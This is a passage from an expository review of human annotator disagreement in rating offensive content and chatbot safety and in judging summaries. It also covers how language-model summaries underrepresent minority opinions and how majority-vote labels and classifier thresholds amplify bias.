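Annotators' beliefs about race were more strongly associated with their ratings than their own race was. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive (r = −0.51), and these scores account for about a quarter of the variation between annotators. Black participants rated the posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 versus 3.59 out of 5).

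The correlation may partly reflect overlap between the scale and the posts. The scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and several of the posts express similar views, such as the claim that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". A person who agrees with a statement on a questionnaire is unlikely to be offended by it in a post. The correlation would also be weaker for predicting a single rating, because it uses each person's average over five posts, which is less noisy than one label.

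The evidence on posts in African American English is much weaker. Racist beliefs correlated only weakly (0.09) with rating these posts as racist, and no belief or identity was significantly associated with finding them offensive. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in their ratings.

In a second study by Sap and colleagues, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six people per post. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. But these posts could contain swear words or slurs, so the raters may have been reacting partly to those rather than to the dialect.

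### Safety ratings of chatbot conversations

In both of these larger collections, only five or six people rated each post, too few to compare groups on a single post. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke unsafe replies. The researchers sought similar numbers of raters from each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and three age groups. After they removed 19 raters for poor work, 104 remained.

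Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe". This method resembles the feature-based labels in Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, but with more opportunities to say yes. If a rater mistakenly answered yes to each question 2% of the time, independently, a completely safe conversation would be rated unsafe 28% of the time. About 33% of the actual verdicts were "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The totals don't show how many of the "unsafe" verdicts came from such mistakes.

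In-house safety experts, who write guidelines for this kind of work, also labelled every conversation. They disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations and were usually stricter. Only the experts found the conversation unsafe in 30% of cases, and only the majority did in 4%. The experts' training and knowledge of company policy may explain much of this, but majority voting probably contributes, because a conversation that 45% of raters considered unsafe would still count as safe.

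Raters from different racial groups disagreed sharply about some chatbot conversations. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters.

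Homan and colleagues then analysed these ratings together with those of another 990 conversations, with 252 raters in total, some of them in India. In simplified form, their model treats the rating that person i gives conversation j as

rating = α + α_i + γ_j + β_1X_1 + … + β_kX_k + ε

α is the baseline, α_i is how strict rater i generally is, and γ_j is how unsafe people generally find conversation j. Each X records whether the rater belongs to a particular group, each β is that group's effect, and ε is unexplained variation.

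Race alone had no clear effect once the researchers held the other traits constant, but combinations of traits did. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were less likely than White raters to call one safe. The estimate for East Asian women is fragile because it comes from a group of only 24 Asian raters, including men. The lynching example could still reflect a real difference between racial groups, because an average over hundreds of conversations can hide a large difference on the few that concern a particular group's history.

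### How much disagreement the text predicts

Moderators would find it useful to know in advance which comments will divide people. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models to predict this from the text alone, using the comments from Kumar and colleagues and two other English collections with graded ratings. The usual measure of spread is variance, but this does not show directly whether people form two opposed camps. The researchers therefore propose an opposition index:

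index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

P_low, P_mid and P_high are the shares of annotators who chose the low, middle and high parts of the scale. The comment about men insulting their girlfriends had three ratings at the bottom and two at the top, so its index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. If one person had chosen the bottom, three the middle and one the top, the index would be 2 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16.

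Models predicted disagreement from the text moderately well, with correlations between predicted and actual variance of about 0.3 to 0.45. On the comments from Kumar and colleagues, they detected whether there was any disagreement with an F1 of 0.92. But about 85% of those comments had some disagreement, so a model that always predicted it would have scored the same.

The models did worst on the most divisive items, predicting about 0.4 where the observed index was close to 1. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that these items are rare, that the ratings contain noise, and that the cause may lie in the annotators rather than the text. Noise is a serious possibility because the panels were small, with an average of four annotators per item in one collection. If 70% of the population would choose the lowest rating and 30% the highest, four people would split evenly 26% of the time. The observed index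 would then be 1, although the population's index was 0.6.

The rating scale also affects how much disagreement researchers find. Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that finer scales produce more variation than yes-or-no labels, so a dataset rated on a five-point scale can look more divided than one with yes-or-no labels, even if people's opinions are the same.

### How well demographics predict one person's labels

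A difference between group averages may reveal little about any one member, and assuming otherwise is known as the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski and colleagues examined how useful group membership is for prediction, using data from 5,002 annotators in Kumar and colleagues' collection.

The baseline model has a shared language component that processes the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's own labels. A second model adds a layer shared by everyone in the same group, such as an age band. A third has the same extra layer but shuffles people between the groups at random. If demographics helped, the second model should have done better than both of the others.

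The researchers found no significant benefit from grouping annotators by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. On women's labels, the average F1 score (out of 100) was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. On men's labels, it was 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, respectively.

This shows that demographics add little once a model has examples of a person's judgements, though they may still help when nothing else is known about the person. Here, the examples averaged about 22 per person before the researchers set some aside for testing. Gordon and colleagues (2022) reported that demographic information helped on the same collection, but they compared their model with one that predicted a single combined label for everyone, so the two findings are compatible.

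Homan and colleagues found that the identities of the rater and the conversation alone accounted for about 59% of the variation in ratings. Adding race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60%. The group variables added little because a person's general strictness already includes any effect their background has on it.

Orlikowski and colleagues warned that their language model was small and that a larger one might make better use of demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports that training large language models with annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of individual ratings either. Training on individuals' own labels improved those predictions by a relatively large margin.

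Kumar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the score above which Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, would hide a comment. A single threshold for everyone matched people's wishes 37% of the time. Separate thresholds for age groups, the most useful demographic division, reached 44%, and personal thresholds reached 68%. The advantage of personal thresholds is probably exaggerated, because the researchers seem to have fitted each one to the same 20 comments they scored it on, and anyone who wanted nothing hidden counted as a perfect match.

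Demographics may predict judgements better when the content is about particular groups. Orlikowski and colleagues expected this, since they had tested a broad notion of toxicity and only one trait at a time. The reactions to the lynching conversation support that expectation, but one example cannot show how much prediction would improve. For now, group averages are better for checking whose views a panel of annotators leaves out than for predicting how a particular person will label a text.

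Nationality has similar limits. Xu and Jurgens cite a 2024 study by Davani and colleagues in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did. Evidence from languages other than English is thinner. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's Arabic study, the three Moroccan annotators differed from one another far more than the three Egyptians did, so anyone who hired only one Moroccan annotator could have mistaken that person's standard for a national one.

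## How people judge summaries, and which opinions summaries leave out

People who judge a summary must first decide what it should contain, whereas annotators who label a comment pick from a short list of answers. People who summarise the same text seldom choose the same facts. They also disagree about how good a finished summary is, and even about whether the source supports it. When the source is a collection of opinions, the summariser must decide how much of a short summary to give each conflicting view.

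### Which facts people select

People often disagree about which sentences belong in a summary. *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) cites a 1961 experiment in which even the same person chose different sentences from a text on different occasions. In *Artemis* (2020), five judges each picked up to three sentences for a short summary of a document. At least three judges agreed on an average of only 1.3 sentences per document.

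Some of this disagreement is superficial. *Gold Standard Online Debates Summaries and First Experiments Towards Automatic Summarization* (2017) reports a kappa of only 0.28 between annotators who selected summary sentences from online debates. Debaters often make the same point in different words, so two annotators could want to include the same point but pick different sentences, which would count as disagreement.

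When Nenkova and Passonneau published *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), the main public evaluation of summarising software scored each summary against a single human-written one. A person's summary could score as low as 0.1 and a machine's as high as 0.5, depending partly on whose summary was used for comparison. The paper therefore proposed comparing meanings instead of sentences.

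Their pyramid method starts with several people's summaries of the same source. Annotators break these into content units, which are facts no longer than a clause, and give each unit a weight equal to the number of summaries that contain it. In four summaries of articles about the Lockerbie bombing, all four writers mentioned that two Libyans had been accused (weight 4), and three gave the year of the indictment as 1991 (weight 3). A new summary then receives the score

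P = D / Max

where D is the total weight of its content units and Max is the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach.

Suppose two facts have a weight of 4 and four facts have a weight of 3. The best four-fact summaries contain both weight-4 facts and any two of the weight-3 facts, for a total weight of 14. There are six such summaries, and each scores 1. A summary with one fact of weight 4, one of weight 3, one of weight 1 and one that appears in no model summary has a total weight of 8 and scores 8/14 = 0.57.

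The method allows for different, equally good choices, but it still ranks facts by popularity. A fact that one writer in four selected belongs in the ideal summary only after all the more popular facts. This is reasonable for news if the writers are equally competent, as Nenkova and colleagues assume. If the same rule were applied to opinions, a short summary would leave out a view held by a quarter of the participants.

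The weights also depend on who wrote the model summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau found 34–40 distinct content units in four 100-word summaries of the same articles and about 60 in ten such summaries. One person's summary of articles about a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three other people's summaries but 0.52 against nine. It lacked several facts, such as the president's role in ending a strike, that few of the first three writers mentioned but many of the later ones did. The researchers concluded that a stable score needs at least five model summaries.

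### How good a summary is

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of machine-written news summaries from experts and crowd workers. Both groups rated coherence, fluency, relevance (whether the summary selects the important content) and consistency (another name for faithfulness). The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 after the first round to 0.71 after a second, in which they reconsidered scores on which they had differed widely and could see the other experts' scores. Some of the increase must come from corrected mistakes, but some probably comes from experts moving their scores towards one another's.

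Agreement among the experts also varied with the quality they were rating. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which reanalysed the data, reports an alpha of 0.80 for consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. The experts largely agreed on whether a summary was accurate but agreed less on whether it had picked the right content, which is the kind of disagreement the pyramid method was designed to handle.

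The crowd workers' alphas were between 0.48 and 0.51 for all four qualities. *Rating Roulette* takes this as a sign that the workers understood the task less well. However, they agreed moderately with one another and hardly at all with the experts. When Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for every summary, the correlation between the two groups was close to zero. The workers' scores also looked similar across the four qualities, so they may have rated their general impression of the summary each time. If so, their agreement would reflect a shared shortcut, a possibility that Chew and colleagues raised about annotators in general.

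Choosing between two summaries is easier than rating one on a scale. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked paid labellers which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better. The posts came from TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection of posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. The labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

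If people pick the first and second summary equally often, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46. The researchers had designed the task, so they are unlikely to have disagreed because they misunderstood it. The team collected only one label for most comparisons, so the data cannot show which pairs people would have disagreed on. A model trained on such comparisons tends to learn the more common preference.

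### Summaries that are neither faithful nor unfaithful

Some summaries are neither clearly faithful nor clearly unfaithful to their source, even though faithfulness seems like the one quality with a right answer. For example, an article might say that a match took place at Wembley Stadium, while the summary says it took place in London. The article never mentions London, but the summary wouldn't mislead anyone.

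FaithBench, a set of ten machine-written summaries for each of 75 articles, has two labels for borderline cases, "benign" and "questionable". Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, explain that annotators mark a passage as "unwanted" if it contradicts the article or adds unsupported information. They mark it as "benign" if it is missing from the article but supported by general knowledge, and as "questionable" if they cannot tell which label applies. Tamber and colleagues then gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators had chosen. This produced 396 unwanted, 67 questionable, 84 benign and 203 fully consistent summaries, so about a fifth of the 750 were benign or questionable.

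The proportion of unfaithful summaries depends on how researchers treat that fifth. Counting only the unwanted summaries as unfaithful gives 53%, and adding the benign and questionable ones gives 73%. Both figures are high because FaithBench uses articles selected for disagreement between automatic detectors. The original FaithBench evaluation treated questionable summaries as unfaithful and benign ones as faithful, whereas Tamber and colleagues excluded both from their main accuracy tests.

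They also had a language model judge each summary after showing it the annotations for the other nine summaries of the same article. The model labelled 81% of the unwanted summaries and 13% of the consistent ones unfaithful. For the grey cases, the figures were 57% for questionable summaries and 40% for benign ones. Adding "benign" as a third option hardly helped, since the model labelled only 10 of the 84 benign summaries that way.

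Some summary sentences can be read in two ways. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a summary in which Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The source article supports this if it means that Merkel spoke after Trump's comments and after Brexit, but not if it means that Trump had commented on Brexit.

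Koupaee and colleagues propose labelling a summary "ambiguous" when the source has more than one plausible reading and these lead to opposite verdicts on the summary. Professional linguists applied this definition to 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts settled the final labels. In the final labels, 131 sentences (17%) were ambiguous. The causes were split fairly evenly among unstated inferences, words or grammar with several meanings, and information taken out of its original context.

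These sentences are hard to detect automatically. The researchers asked a language model 41 times whether a sentence was faithful and treated a nearly even split as a sign of ambiguity. This method's accuracy, averaged over ambiguous and unambiguous sentences, was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Inconsistency in a model's answers is therefore a poor guide to whether people could reasonably disagree. Accuracy rose to 71% when several copies of the model argued for assigned, opposing verdicts and the detector considered whether both sides had made sound arguments.

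When the researchers removed the ambiguous sentences, the automatic evaluators they tested agreed more closely with the human labels. This would be expected if annotators had labelled those sentences according to whichever reading came to mind. Koupaee and colleagues recommend filtering out such cases before measuring faithfulness. That makes the test of the evaluators fairer, but it can make the system that wrote the summaries look better than it is, because some readers will misread the ambiguous sentences and be misinformed. Reporting the share of ambiguous sentences separately would show how often the system writes them.

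### When most of a summary is right

Most faithfulness benchmarks have one human label for each whole summary. Researchers usually call a summary unfaithful if it contains even one sentence that the source doesn't support. If each sentence scores 1 when the source supports it and 0 when it doesn't, the summary's label should equal its lowest sentence score.

Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators are more lenient than the strict rule, under which one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If only the second sentence of a three-sentence summary is unsupported, the scores are 1, 0 and 1. The minimum is 0, so the summary is unfaithful. The mean is 0.67, and an annotator who goes by an overall impression will often call the summary faithful.

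The benchmarks they studied have no human labels for individual sentences, so they had five language models judge every sentence. They then tested whether the minimum or the mean of those judgements correlated better with the human label for the whole summary. The table gives the correlations for the largest model, followed by the results of a manual review.

| Benchmark | Correlation with minimum | Correlation with mean | "Faithful" summaries in which all five models faulted a sentence | Faulted sentences that a human reviewer found unsupported |
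|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the mean did better whichever model judged the sentences. On the other two benchmarks, it did better with three of the five models. The small differences on those two benchmarks do not rule out lenient labelling. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean was ahead by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels came from annotators who accepted any summary that was at least half right.

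The mean can also correlate better with human labels when annotators always follow the strict rule, because one misjudged sentence can change the minimum from 1 to 0 but changes the mean less. For example, if 90% of the sentences in three-sentence summaries are supported and a model misjudges 15% of sentences at random, these annotators' labels would have a correlation of 0.46 with the minimum and 0.48 with the mean. The annotators would wrongly appear biased.

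Zhang and colleagues anticipated this problem and calculated how often a model could err on each benchmark before the comparison became misleading. The limit was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other. On the other two benchmarks, any model that did better than random guessing was accurate enough. In a human check of 492 sentences, all five models' error rates were within the limits. The calculation assumes that a model's errors are independent and equally likely in both directions. But real errors probably cluster, since a model that misunderstands an article may misjudge several sentences about it.

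The manual review is easier to interpret. The researchers selected summaries that were labelled "faithful" even though all five models had flagged at least one sentence as unsupported. A reviewer compared the flagged sentences with the source and found that 61 of the 78, across the four benchmarks, were unsupported. Some summaries labelled faithful therefore contain errors that a careful reader can find.

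HaluEval is weaker evidence about annotators than it looks from its numbers. Tamber and colleagues describe its hallucinations as generated by ChatGPT, so its labels may record which summaries were deliberately corrupted, without any annotator having judged them. Many of the errors in its "faithful" summaries were website boilerplate that had leaked into the original text. Without HaluEval, the case for averaging rests mainly on AggreFact-Other, which pools several older datasets with different labelling schemes. Later researchers converted those labels to a yes or no, and the conversion itself could have hidden some errors.

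Labels can track the share of correct sentences even when annotators don't mean to give partial credit. Someone who applies the strict rule but overlooks half of all unsupported sentences will pass a summary with one error half the time, but a summary with three errors only one time in eight. Asking for a verdict on every sentence would help whether annotators are averaging or missing errors, but it may not be enough. In a further test on two datasets with human labels for sentences, Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within sentences. Annotators had accepted some sentences that contained an unsupported claim.

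A model trained on these labels would learn that a mostly accurate summary is acceptable. It might also learn to write longer summaries, in which each error lowers the average less: one invented sentence out of three gives a mean of 0.67, while one out of ten gives 0.90. Zhang and colleagues warn that models may inherit the bias, but they did not train one to test this. The labels also distort comparisons between automatic fact-checkers. If researchers rank these by agreement with human labels, a program that averages sentence scores can rank above one that catches every unsupported sentence.

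### Summarising what thousands of people think

Governments and citizens' assemblies have begun to consider using language models to summarise large numbers of public comments. A summary can misrepresent these comments by leaving out some people's opinions, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank to measure how well summaries represent people's opinions. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions by asking 300 people in the United States ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and how suitable it was for making policy. They also compared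 it with a second summary.

Six people rated each summary, but each judged it against a different opinion, so every item in the dataset has a single annotator. If one person gives a summary 5 for representing their view and another gives it 2, the summary may have covered only the first person's view, or the second person may rate more harshly, and the data don't show which. The researchers cite earlier work showing that single labels are adequate for training a model on a large dataset. That is a reasonable defence of the training data, but it does not make any individual rating more reliable.

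General-purpose language models were poor substitutes for these raters. Given the same instructions and items, the models produced scores that never correlated above 0.4 with people's. The researchers therefore trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgements. On the remaining items, its average correlation with people was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in that test.

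DeliberationJudge scored summaries by 18 language models. Overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models did better as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, and then stopped improving.

To study minority opinions more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives. They counted participants as the minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most Americans. All the models represented minority opinions less well than other opinions, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on DeliberationJudge's scale, so the larger gap is a little under two-thirds of a point on the raters' scale.

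People can misjudge whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Most models represented these less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two methods picked out almost entirely different people. One participant who thought their opinion was unusual had written that more data on tariffs was needed, which many others also thought. Another, who used AI to help ferment kombucha, did not think their opinion was unusual at all, but the software classified it as unusual.

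All of these gaps come from DeliberationJudge's scores, and nobody checked whether the minority participants felt less well represented. The researchers did test whether DeliberationJudge ranked five summarising models in the same order as people did. For representativeness, the rank correlation was 0.60, which a random ordering would match or exceed about one time in six. The direction of the gaps is consistent enough to take seriously, but their size is uncertain.

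### Whether minorities lose more than their share

Even a proportional summary gives a minority less room. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 people support a tariff and 100 oppose it. A proportional ten-sentence summary would give nine sentences to supporters and one to opponents. Nine sentences can cover several reasons, so a typical supporter will probably find their own among them. The single sentence for opponents can cover fewer, so an opponent may reasonably feel less well represented. But the summary amplifies the majority only if opponents get less than a tenth of it.

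The DeliberationBank study did not measure how much space each summary gave each view, so the gaps it found are compatible with proportional summaries. The researchers attribute the wider gap on tariffs to the smaller number of minority responses there, and a proportional summary would produce the same pattern. They also compared randomly chosen groups of the same relative sizes and found a gap of only 0.001–0.002, which shows that unequal group sizes alone do not create a gap in the scores. The comparison does not test whether the summaries were proportional, because a random group has the same mix of common and rare opinions as everyone else.

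Proportionality may also be the wrong aim. An official looking for objections to a policy might want every distinct argument mentioned once, however few people made it, and a proportional summary can still leave out a minority's argument. If a tenth of people hold a view, their share of a four-sentence summary is less than half a sentence, so the writer must either omit the view or give it more than its share.

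European Parliament debates are useful for studying which opinions summaries leave out, because each speech has a known author and some of the factors that affect how it is summarised are unrelated to how many people share its view. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five language models summarise 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches in total. They had another model reconstruct what every speaker had said from each summary, then measured how similar each reconstruction was to the original speech. The reconstruction fails if the summary leaves out a speaker or credits the speech to somebody else.

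The summaries represented speakers in the middle of a debate poorly. The researchers' regression for Claude Sonnet 4 implies a similarity score of about 0.46 for the first speaker, 0.16 for someone two-thirds of the way through and 0.22 for the last. Some of the preference for early speakers may be sensible, since they often include the member who drafted the report under discussion. But on the same debates, Anthropic's two Claude models favoured early speakers, the small models Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favoured late ones and often left out the middle entirely, and GPT-5 showed little preference. Neither the importance of the speeches nor the popularity of the views in them can fully explain these differences.

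Order does not matter in every setting. In DeliberationBank, rearranging the opinions made no meaningful difference to the summaries. A likely reason is that many participants made similar points anonymously, so a point the model missed in one place would turn up again elsewhere. A parliamentary summary, by contrast, has to keep track of who said what.

Cunningham and colleagues found two other differences after allowing for speaking order. The models represented speeches in less widely used languages less accurately, even when working from the official English translations. Translation errors may partly explain this, as may the similarity measure, which is less reliable in those languages. The Claude models also covered speeches by left-of-centre parties more fully than those by other parties, mostly by including more of their content rather than by distorting what other parties said. This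 lean did not simply favour the largest group in the parliament, which was the centre-right European People's Party.

Telling models to "give equal attention to all speakers" did not remove the effect of speaking order. Splitting the work into stages helped more. In the most thorough version, a model first summarised each speech separately under headings such as "position" and "proposal", then combined the summaries under each heading, and finally wrote the overall summary. For Claude Sonnet 4, the regression implies that this raised the lowest point from 0.16 to 0.25. It also lowered the first speaker's score from 0.46 to 0.38, so part of the greater equality came from covering the favoured speakers less well. The differences between languages and parties remained.

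### Combining opinions before writing

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) go further and separate the decision about whose opinions to include from the writing of the summary. They tested the idea on 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each. One language model records whether each critic liked each of seven aspects of the film, such as its plot, performances and pacing. A formula combines these records into one set of verdicts, and a second model turns the verdicts into prose.

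The formula looks for the set of verdicts w that disagrees least with the critics taken together:

D(w) = Σ_c Σ_j |w_j − c_j|

Here w_j is the combined verdict on aspect j (1 for good, 0 for bad) and c_j is critic c's opinion of it. The researchers describe the result as a compromise that avoids simple majority voting. However, the formula doesn't link the aspects, so each can be settled separately. If 60 critics liked the pacing and 34 disliked it, the verdict "good" has a total disagreement of 34 and the verdict "bad" has 60. The formula chooses "good", as a majority vote would, and produces a mixed verdict only in an exact tie. The writing model then receives only the verdict that the pacing is good, without the opinions of the 34 critics who disliked it.

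The reported results are nevertheless positive for weaker models. The language model GPT-4.1 scored how clearly each summary expressed disagreement among the critics, on a scale up to 10. The small model LLaMA-3B's score rose from 1.2 when it worked directly from the reviews to 6.4 when it used the combined verdicts. Some of that gain came from avoiding failures, since LLaMA-3B had sometimes produced code instead of a summary. GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.1. It could already report that critics were divided, and the formula removed the information it needed to do so.

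Working from the reviews of *The Words*, for example, GPT-5 wrote that critics found the plot confusing but that the performances and the film's look received some praise. When given the combined verdicts instead, it called the performances committed and the plotting thin. Summaries of the second kind can seem balanced because they mix good and bad verdicts, and GPT-4.1 may have given them credit for that, but they leave out any disagreement between critics about the same aspect of a film.

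Passing the counts to the writing model would fix this, because it could then report that about a third of the critics disliked the pacing. Aghaebe and colleagues cite a related 2025 method by Huang and colleagues, in which a model works out how common each opinion is before writing. Larger models covered minority opinions better with this method, but smaller ones were less consistent because they had trouble counting the opinions.

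## How a classifier turns a split vote into a one-sided verdict

A classifier can drop a minority view on thousands of items, whereas a summary that drops one misrepresents a single debate or film. This is because the classifier gives the same verdict to all the items it cannot distinguish. Two ordinary steps are enough to cause this: the vote that creates the gold labels, and the cut-off that turns the classifier's probability into a yes or no.

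### From 60% to 100%

Suppose five annotators label a set of comments, and each calls every comment toxic with probability 0.6, independently of the others. About 60% of all their labels will be "toxic". The majority label is "toxic" when at least three of the five choose it, which happens with probability

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

So about 68% of the comments receive the gold label "toxic". The other 32% are just as severe but happened to draw three or more lenient votes. A bigger panel makes the gold labels more one-sided, because chance has less influence on the majority. With 11 annotators, 75% of the gold labels would be "toxic", and with 101 annotators about 98% would be, although 40% of the individual votes would still be lenient.

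A classifier trained on the five-person gold labels can learn only that "toxic" is more common, because nothing in the text predicts which comments received which label. If it outputs "toxic" every time, it matches the gold label on 68% of comments. If it outputs "toxic" for a random 68% of comments, to preserve the proportions in the gold labels, it matches on only 0.683² + 0.317² = 57%. Anyone who selects classifiers by accuracy will therefore prefer the one that labels every comment toxic.

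The classifier's internal probabilities need not exaggerate at all. Training usually penalises a classifier according to how little probability it gave to the correct label. If a share s of similar comments has the gold label "toxic" and the classifier gives them a probability q, the average penalty is

L(q) = −s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q = s. A well-trained classifier would therefore give each comment a probability of 0.68, or 0.60 if it learned from the individual votes. The majority vote adds 8 percentage points to the annotators' 60%, and a cut-off of 0.5 adds another 32, so the classifier flags every comment. Training on individual votes would not fix this by itself, since 0.60 is also above the cut-off. A stricter cut-off, such as 0.7, would not flag 60% of the comments either, because they all have the same probability and the classifier would flag none of them.

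Real comments differ, and the verdicts become less one-sided as the text separates the two labels better. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) derives a formula for the most accurate possible classifier in an idealised case where the measurements it uses follow bell curves. Let D be the distance between the average toxic comment and the average non-toxic one, in standard deviations. If 68% of the gold labels are "toxic", the formula implies that this classifier calls 94% of comments toxic when D is 0.5, 80% when D is 1 and 71% when D is 2. Because the classifier is already as accurate as possible, any adjustment that brings the share back to 68% reduces accuracy.

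Some exaggeration is easier to remove. Leino and colleagues found that the usual training method gives too much weight to features that are only weakly related to the label, especially when training data is scarce. If more of these features point towards one label than the other, the classifier overuses that label even when the two are equally common in the data. In a test on a subjective judgement, whether people had labelled a face "attractive", removing the overweighted features eliminated 95% of the bias in the network's predictions without making it less accurate.

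The overall lean toward "toxic" can even shrink. Suppose each annotator calls a comment toxic with probability 0.9 in half of the comments and 0.3 in the other half, and the classifier can tell the halves apart. The votes are again 60% "toxic", but the majority labels are 58% "toxic" and the classifier's verdicts are 50%. The size and direction of the change depend on how the disagreement is spread across the items.

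### A network trained on judgements of faces

An experiment on judgements of emotion isolates the effect of the second step. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people 100 arrays of 12 faces, each for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each array were, on average, more sad or more happy. The researchers had blended photographs of sad and happy expressions in 50 steps, so they could calculate the right answer. They made exactly half of the arrays more sad, but participants answered "more sad" for 53% of all the arrays.

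The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of which were again more sad. The network classified 65% as more sad. Only one person had judged each training array, so majority voting could not have added to the lean towards "more sad".

To find out why the lean grew, Glickman and Sharot retrained the network on other sets of labels. One set was correct. Another was correct except for 3% of the labels, which they had switched to create a lean towards "more sad". A third set had random labels with the same 3-point lean.

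| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Lean in the labels (points above 50%) | Network's accuracy | Lean in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| Correct, with a small lean | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random, with a small lean | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The lean was the same size in the last three sets, so the outcomes differed because of how consistent the labels were. When the labels were nearly correct, the network could predict them from the faces, and the lean could add little to its accuracy. When the labels were random, the faces predicted nothing, so the network could do no better than answer "more sad" every time, which matched 53% of its training labels. This is the same result as in the toxicity example, where every comment had the same probability.

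People's answers fall between these extremes. Suppose that, without any lean, people would call an array sad 48% of the time. A 3-point lean raises this to 51%, and a network that returns the more likely answer then calls all such arrays sad. The less consistent people are, the more arrays lie close to 50%, where a small lean can change the network's answer. This explanation fits the table, although the researchers did not report how many arrays were that close to 50%.

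### What happened to people who saw the network's answers

Glickman and Sharot next recruited 50 new participants, who called 49.9% of arrays "more sad" when working alone. The participants then judged 300 arrays in six blocks. For each array, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change theirs. When the network disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time.

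Their first answers to each array also drifted, from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's verdict on that array, so they could not have been copying it and had apparently learned the network's bias toward "more sad".

Human partners had no such effect. Another group saw answers from people who had been shown the original participants' answers. This group called 50.6% of arrays "more sad" beforehand and 51.5% while seeing the answers, not a significant change. When a partner disagreed, they changed their answer only 11% of the time.

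The researchers also misled two groups about whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the group that thought the network was a person, "more sad" answers rose from 50.5% in the first block to 55.3% in the last. In the group that thought human answers came from an AI, they rose from 49.0% to 54.6%. Both the network's stronger bias and people's beliefs about AI therefore contributed to the shift, and people who trust a system may pick up even a weak bias from it.

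The network was right on 66% of the test arrays, compared with 63% for the original participants, so people could have become slightly more accurate by learning from it while also picking up its bias. In a different task, where people estimated what share of moving dots was heading to the right, an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. It is unknown how long any of these effects last.

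### What carries over to tasks without a right answer

Glickman and Sharot could call a 53% rate of "more sad" answers a bias because the face task had a measurable right answer. The right answer depended on how they had blended the photographs, not on what the people in them had felt. Offensiveness has no comparable right answer, so if annotators call 60% of a set of comments toxic, no calculation can establish that the true figure is 50%.

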